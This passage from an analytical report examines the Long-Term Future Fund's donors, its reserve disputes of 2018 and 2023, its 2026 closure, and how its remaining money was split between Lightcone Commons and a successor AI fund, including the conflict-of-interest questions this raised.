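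One of the Fund's managers replied by pointing to its long, recent payout report. The manager thought relatively few grants depended on longtermist philosophy, though many made sense only if there was a non-trivial chance of an AI or biological catastrophe in the next 20 to 100 years.

The critic, who had some experience with how diseases spread through the air, thought that effective altruists working on pandemics lacked expertise and tended to trust people who shared their values over leading specialists. The critic also said EA Funds had no real system for preventing conflicts of interest. The manager asked for examples of pandemic grants that the Fund should have refused or made. The critic offered to talk privately but did not want to dispute individual grants in public.

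The exchange included no examples, so it offers little evidence on whether the managers favoured friends. The complaint about expertise had some basis, since Linch acknowledged in the appeal that the Fund had no technical expert in biosecurity at the time. Anyone could apply at any time, and Linch argued that this let the Fund rely less on informal networks, but open applications do not remove conflicts of interest when managers know many of the applicants. In 2026, a commenter on *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* wrote that such conflicts were inevitable in so small a field and acceptable if people recognised them.

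### Donors from 2024 to 2026

Little is public about who supported the Fund after the match. It sought donations on Manifund around the end of 2024, and GWWC's Risks and Resilience Fund continued to rely on it, but these channels don't give a usable total of donations for the period.

The British accounts show that income for the four funds' grants fell by about 60% in the year to June 2025, but they don't break that income down by donor. Open Philanthropy's grants to the whole charity fell from £14.4 million to £7.1 million, but this is weak evidence about the Fund because several large projects were leaving Effective Ventures. For the following year, EA Funds planned to look for more donors giving between $1,000 and $50,000 a year and to keep more of its existing ones.

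From July 2023 until it closed, the Fund paid out about $13 million by our estimate. It started that period with about $1 million, so it must have received at least $12 million. Matched gifts and the match itself account for $5.25 million, leaving about $7 million or more from other sources. Part of this could be Open Philanthropy's May 2023 award, if the money arrived after June. Much of the rest probably came from individuals and institutions whose gifts never appeared on the dashboard. In September 2023, Linch mentioned that several large donors, including institutions other than Open Philanthropy, were considering a gift.

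Some money was still due to the Fund after its managers announced the closure. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), by Giving What We Can (GWWC), commits donations received before October 2026 to the Fund and to Longview's fund, which was also closing. GWWC made this commitment because it believed both funds could still spend the money well in a final round. It planned a separate evaluation in early 2027 of the new AI fund at EA Funds, which had a different team and scope.

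## How much did the Fund keep in reserve, and where did its last money go?

The Fund apparently never published a policy on how much money to keep in reserve and why. Its balance depended on when donors gave and how often the managers made grants. It was about $1 million in both April 2018 and July 2023. In 2018 that was more than a year of unspent donations, but in 2023 it was enough for about one month of grants.

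| Date | Balance | How long it would have lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Late January 2018 | $348,167 | More than 20 years at the 2017 rate |
| April 2018 | over $1 million | More than 60 years at the 2017 rate |
| November 2018, before that month's round | about $120,000 | Six weeks at the 2018 rate |
| June 2020 | £261,046 (British charity only) | Under three months at the 2020 rate |
| July 2023 | $992,870.53 | One month at the rate the managers wanted |
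| August 2026 | about $3.7 million | 12 to 16 months at the estimated recent rate |

We calculated the last column from the payout figures. The periods in the first two rows are so long because the Fund made only one small grant in 2017.

### The dispute of 2018

In late January 2018, Henry Stanley, who had donated through EA Funds, pointed out in *EA Funds hands out money very infrequently* that the four funds together held about $1.1 million, with no commitment about when they would grant it. The Long-Term Future Fund held $348,167 of this, which a commenter put at 95% of all the money it had ever received. CEA told Stanley that fund managers had a lot of discretion over timing and tended to make large grants infrequently.

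Stanley set out his objections more fully in April. He argued that delay made donations less valuable, because effective altruist organisations had said in a 2017 survey that a donation in a year's time was worth 12% less to them than one now. CEA held the money as cash, so it earned nothing, while short-term US government bonds paid about 1.7% a year. Donors also had no schedule for payouts, so they couldn't judge whether to give straight to a charity instead. He added, as a weaker point, that a fund's direction might drift further from what the donor had in mind the longer it held the money.

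The first two objections differ a lot in size. On a balance of $1 million, the 12% rate implies a loss of about $120,000 a year, while bonds would have earned about $17,000, or a seventh as much (our calculation). Stanley's case therefore depended mostly on the 12% figure. He was surprised that it was so high, given how much money these organisations could get from Open Philanthropy. Beckstead also didn't think his grantees were very short of money, which is another reason to doubt the figure.

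Some balances quoted that year were out of date. Stanley's April post repeats his January figures to the dollar for all four funds, so they were at least two months old. In July another forum user, Evan Gaensbauer, gave the April balance as $348,167, which was the January figure, but elsewhere in the same post he wrote that the Fund had over $1 million available in April. The balance must have roughly tripled in two or three months, which fits Beckstead's mention of an influx of cryptocurrency gifts.

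In April, Beckstead had responded to the early complaints with the closest thing the Fund had to a reserve policy. He expected to make grants about once a year, and each time he would either spend a substantial majority of the money or explain publicly that he had decided to hold it. He admitted he was a few months behind his unpublished schedule and planned to use up the balance by 1 July.

When Gaensbauer wrote on 22 July, the only grant the public could see was still the 2017 one to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research on existential risk. He objected to the delay and to what he saw as a broken promise. EA Funds' website had led donors to expect grants to newer organisations, but Beckstead was not reviewing unsolicited proposals from small projects because he had no time to vet them. He sent those applicants to another programme, EA Grants, which was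 closed to applications. Gaensbauer urged people to stop giving to Beckstead's two funds until CEA published a better plan, considered hiring more managers or asked donors what they wanted.

Beckstead replied that he had just recommended grants that would use up the money. He had made few before then because Open Philanthropy, where he also worked, had far more to give and could pay for most of the grants he favoured. He regretted the wording on the website.

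A shortage of suitable grants explains the idle balance better than a decision to save for a lean year. Beckstead was meant to use the Fund for grants he couldn't make through Open Philanthropy, and he had found fewer of those than he expected. One commenter concluded that giving to the Fund was about as useful as giving to Open Philanthropy, which would leave little reason to have a separate fund. Gaensbauer later accepted that Beckstead had acted in good faith, and blamed CEA's poor communication. He also thought the delay had wasted time more than money, because most donors would probably have chosen similar charities themselves.

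Beckstead's four grants went out six weeks after his deadline. They totaled somewhat less than the reported balance, and it is unclear why. The roughly $120,000 that a new committee had available in November may have included some of the difference.

The new committee spent money much sooner. In its first round, it granted $95,500 of the $120,000. EA Funds said the rest was left over because of the short timetable, and expected later rounds to be more likely to use the whole balance. The managers could have kept part of the unexpected $715,000 gift of early 2019 for later in the year, but the Long-Term Future Fund's *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) lists $923,150 in recommended grants for that round.

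### The shortage of 2023

In July 2023 the Fund's reserve covered only about a month of planned spending. In August the Fund announced that it had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants its managers considered good enough to fund. The managers expected to make several of these grants after the fundraising ended, so some applicants faced a delay and others probably faced rejection.

Some applicants did not know about the hold. In the comments on the Fund's *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023), a reader who had just spoken to an applicant unaware of the hold asked whether the managers had notified the people affected. Another person had applied at the end of April and received neither a notice nor a rejection.

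According to Zhang and colleagues, the Fund's bar for grants rose at the end of 2022 because there was less money for longtermist projects in general. It rose a few more times because the Fund itself was short of cash, and peaked around September 2023. After donors had used up Open Philanthropy's matching offer, the managers lowered the bar to about its level in early 2023.

While the bar was higher, the managers had published a list of hypothetical grants that the Fund would narrowly reject. Zhang and colleagues advised donors to treat the list as grants the Fund would narrowly accept for the next few months. Whether a borderline application succeeded therefore depended partly on the month the managers considered it.

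### How large a reserve would have helped?

A larger reserve would have kept the bar steadier, but money held in reserve doesn't fund projects in the meantime. The timing of gifts gives a rough idea of how much the Fund needed. If 35% of a year's gifts arrive in December, as in EA Funds' early years, and the rest arrive evenly over the other eleven months, a fund that spends the same amount every month would need about 3.2 months of spending in reserve at the end of December. It would still need about 1.5 months at the end of June, and would use up the reserve by the end of November. The Fund's one month of cover in July 2023 was a bit too small even for an ordinary year, at least if its gifts still followed the old pattern.

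The Fund also relied on a few large funders. At its 2022 spending rate, replacing Open Philanthropy's 45% share for six months would have taken about $2 million. If Stanley's 12% figure is right, holding $2 million costs $240,000 a year before interest, or about six grants of the size the Fund usually made in 2023 (our calculations).

Whether a reserve is worth holding depends mainly on what applicants do during a shortage. If they wait a few months and then get their grants, a reserve achieves little. But if they give up, the project may never happen. In 2026, EA Funds said its new fund wanted to reply quickly because people who can't get money in time may start a PhD or take a safer job instead. An unsteady funding bar also wastes money, because in good months the managers fund weaker projects than some they rejected in bad months.

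These are reasonably strong reasons for the Fund to have kept a reserve of several months once it was making ten or twenty grants a month, but they do little to justify its balance in early 2018, when it was making almost no grants.

Donors don't necessarily want their money to sit in a reserve, though. Under Stanley's January post, Elie Hassenfeld, who managed the global health fund, asked whether he should keep about $500,000 for opportunities he couldn't easily fund otherwise. A donor replied that this was too much for a fund of that size, and that more regular grants would probably attract more donations. It is also harder for a fund with a large balance to argue that it needs more. The Fund's most successful known appeal came when it had almost run out of money. Zhang and colleagues hoped that institutions and larger individual donors would eventually give the Fund a longer runway.

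### Why the managers closed the Fund

The Fund had a longer runway by August 2026. Its balance of about $3.7 million would have lasted about 12 months at its average spending rate since April 2024, or 16 months at the lower rate estimated for 2025 and 2026. A shortage of money therefore probably doesn't explain all of the fall in payouts. However, some of this money may have arrived late, and the managers may have promised part of it to applicants.

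In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Caleb Parikh gave his reasons for leaving and noted that the other managers might disagree with some of them. He cited the arrival of other funders, the appeal of other work, the legal burden of unusual grants and his view of what the field lacked. Employees of AI companies were expected to give away billions of dollars, and many people thought this called for more grantmakers. Parikh doubted that time to evaluate grants was the main bottleneck. He thought it mattered more that people notice and act on important things that others overlook.

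He didn't think full-time grantmaking was a good way to develop that kind of judgement. Full-time grantmakers spend little time building organisations or doing research, and their past commitments make it hard for them to change direction quickly. The Fund had relied on part-time managers for this reason, even though its many small grants needed dedicated staff.

EA Funds chose full-time staff for the Fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund. It appointed Lowe Lundin, who had led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, as full-time head and began hiring a second grantmaker. The model was EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund, whose recent success it credited mainly to Karolina Sarek taking a full-time role and hiring a strong team. Full-time staff could well fix the slow replies that applicants complained about in 2023, but it is less clear that they would solve the problem of judgement that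 worried Parikh, who stayed on as an adviser.

### The last $3.7 million

The managers planned to spend about $2.8 million on existing applications and other longtermist projects, and to give the Transformative AI Fund a seed grant of about $0.9 million, which EA Funds rounds up to $1 million. Some donations made through GWWC were still due, so the final amount may be slightly higher. Part of the $2.8 million was to go through the managers' normal process and part through Lightcone Commons, a joint funding platform that the fund manager Oliver Habryka had recently started. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives no amount for either route. A paragraph on the same page, apparently left over from a draft, describes Lightcone Commons as the main route.

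On Lightcone Commons, evaluators rank projects, and each funder decides which evaluators to follow and how much weight to give each. If several funders want to support the same project, they split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. For example, if the Fund put $2 million into a round and another donor put in $6 million, the Fund would pay $25,000 towards a $100,000 project they both wanted to support, and the other donor would pay $75,000.

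Lightcone Commons expected to handle about $20 million in its first round, so the Fund would have supplied about 14% of that if it had put in the whole $2.8 million. The other funders included Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose fortune supports Good Ventures. Sharing costs with them can free up their money for other projects. In the example above, the other donor might have paid the full $100,000 if the Fund had stayed out, and now has $25,000 left for something else. Some of the Fund's last donations may therefore have paid for projects that its co-funders preferred.

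### Did this honour what donors wanted?

The managers saw their duty to donors as doing the most good with the money within the Fund's scope. They had kept control over three quarters of it, so the people donors had trusted would still decide where that share went. Lundin could make recommendations, but the managers would make the final decision. The platform also suited the Fund's usual grantees, because it could pay individuals and companies as well as charities, and it had imported almost all of the Fund's applications that applicants had agreed to share. Splitting the money this way also let the managers finish distributing it without lowering their bar for grants much.

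The argument is weaker for the other quarter. The managers had retired the Fund's name partly because donors had trusted them personally, and by the same reasoning those donors had no particular reason to trust the new team with their money. The new fund's scope is also somewhat different. It supports work on biological and nuclear risks only where they overlap with AI, and may make a few grants on subjects such as digital sentience. Stanley's 2018 worry about drift applies more here than it did to Beckstead's grants.

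The Fund had moved mostly to AI risk in its last years, so many recent donors probably wanted to support similar work. The seed grant also kept a place where people without connections could apply for a small grant at any time. Parikh argued that without the seed grant, the new fund would have had to raise money before it could support anyone.

Choosing Lightcone Commons raised a separate problem, because Habryka helped manage the Fund and also ran the platform. Lightcone normally charges funders two fees on what they grant, 3% for itself and 2% for the evaluators. It waived both on the Fund's contribution. We calculate that they would have come to at most $140,000.

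The commenter who called conflicts of interest inevitable in this field approved of the waiver but considered fees the lesser problem. The managers and Lightcone's staff would probably be giving money to friends and former colleagues, which could bias their choices with or without the waiver. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, where some of the Fund's managers planned to continue making grants, was also a funder in the first round, so some of the same people may have had a say over both funders' money.

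Other funders could check some of the evaluators' work. According to Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*, they can see all applications and almost all evaluations before they commit any money. This access doesn't help the Fund's own donors much. The closure announcement also doesn't mention a rule that managers must step aside when they know an applicant.

By mid-November 2026, Lightcone Commons had decided its first-round grants and posted a report on the results. The Transformative AI Fund had promised its first quarterly report before the end of the year and had apparently not published it by early December. The $2.8 million and $0.9 million are amounts the managers planned in August, so neither belongs in the Fund's paid-out total.
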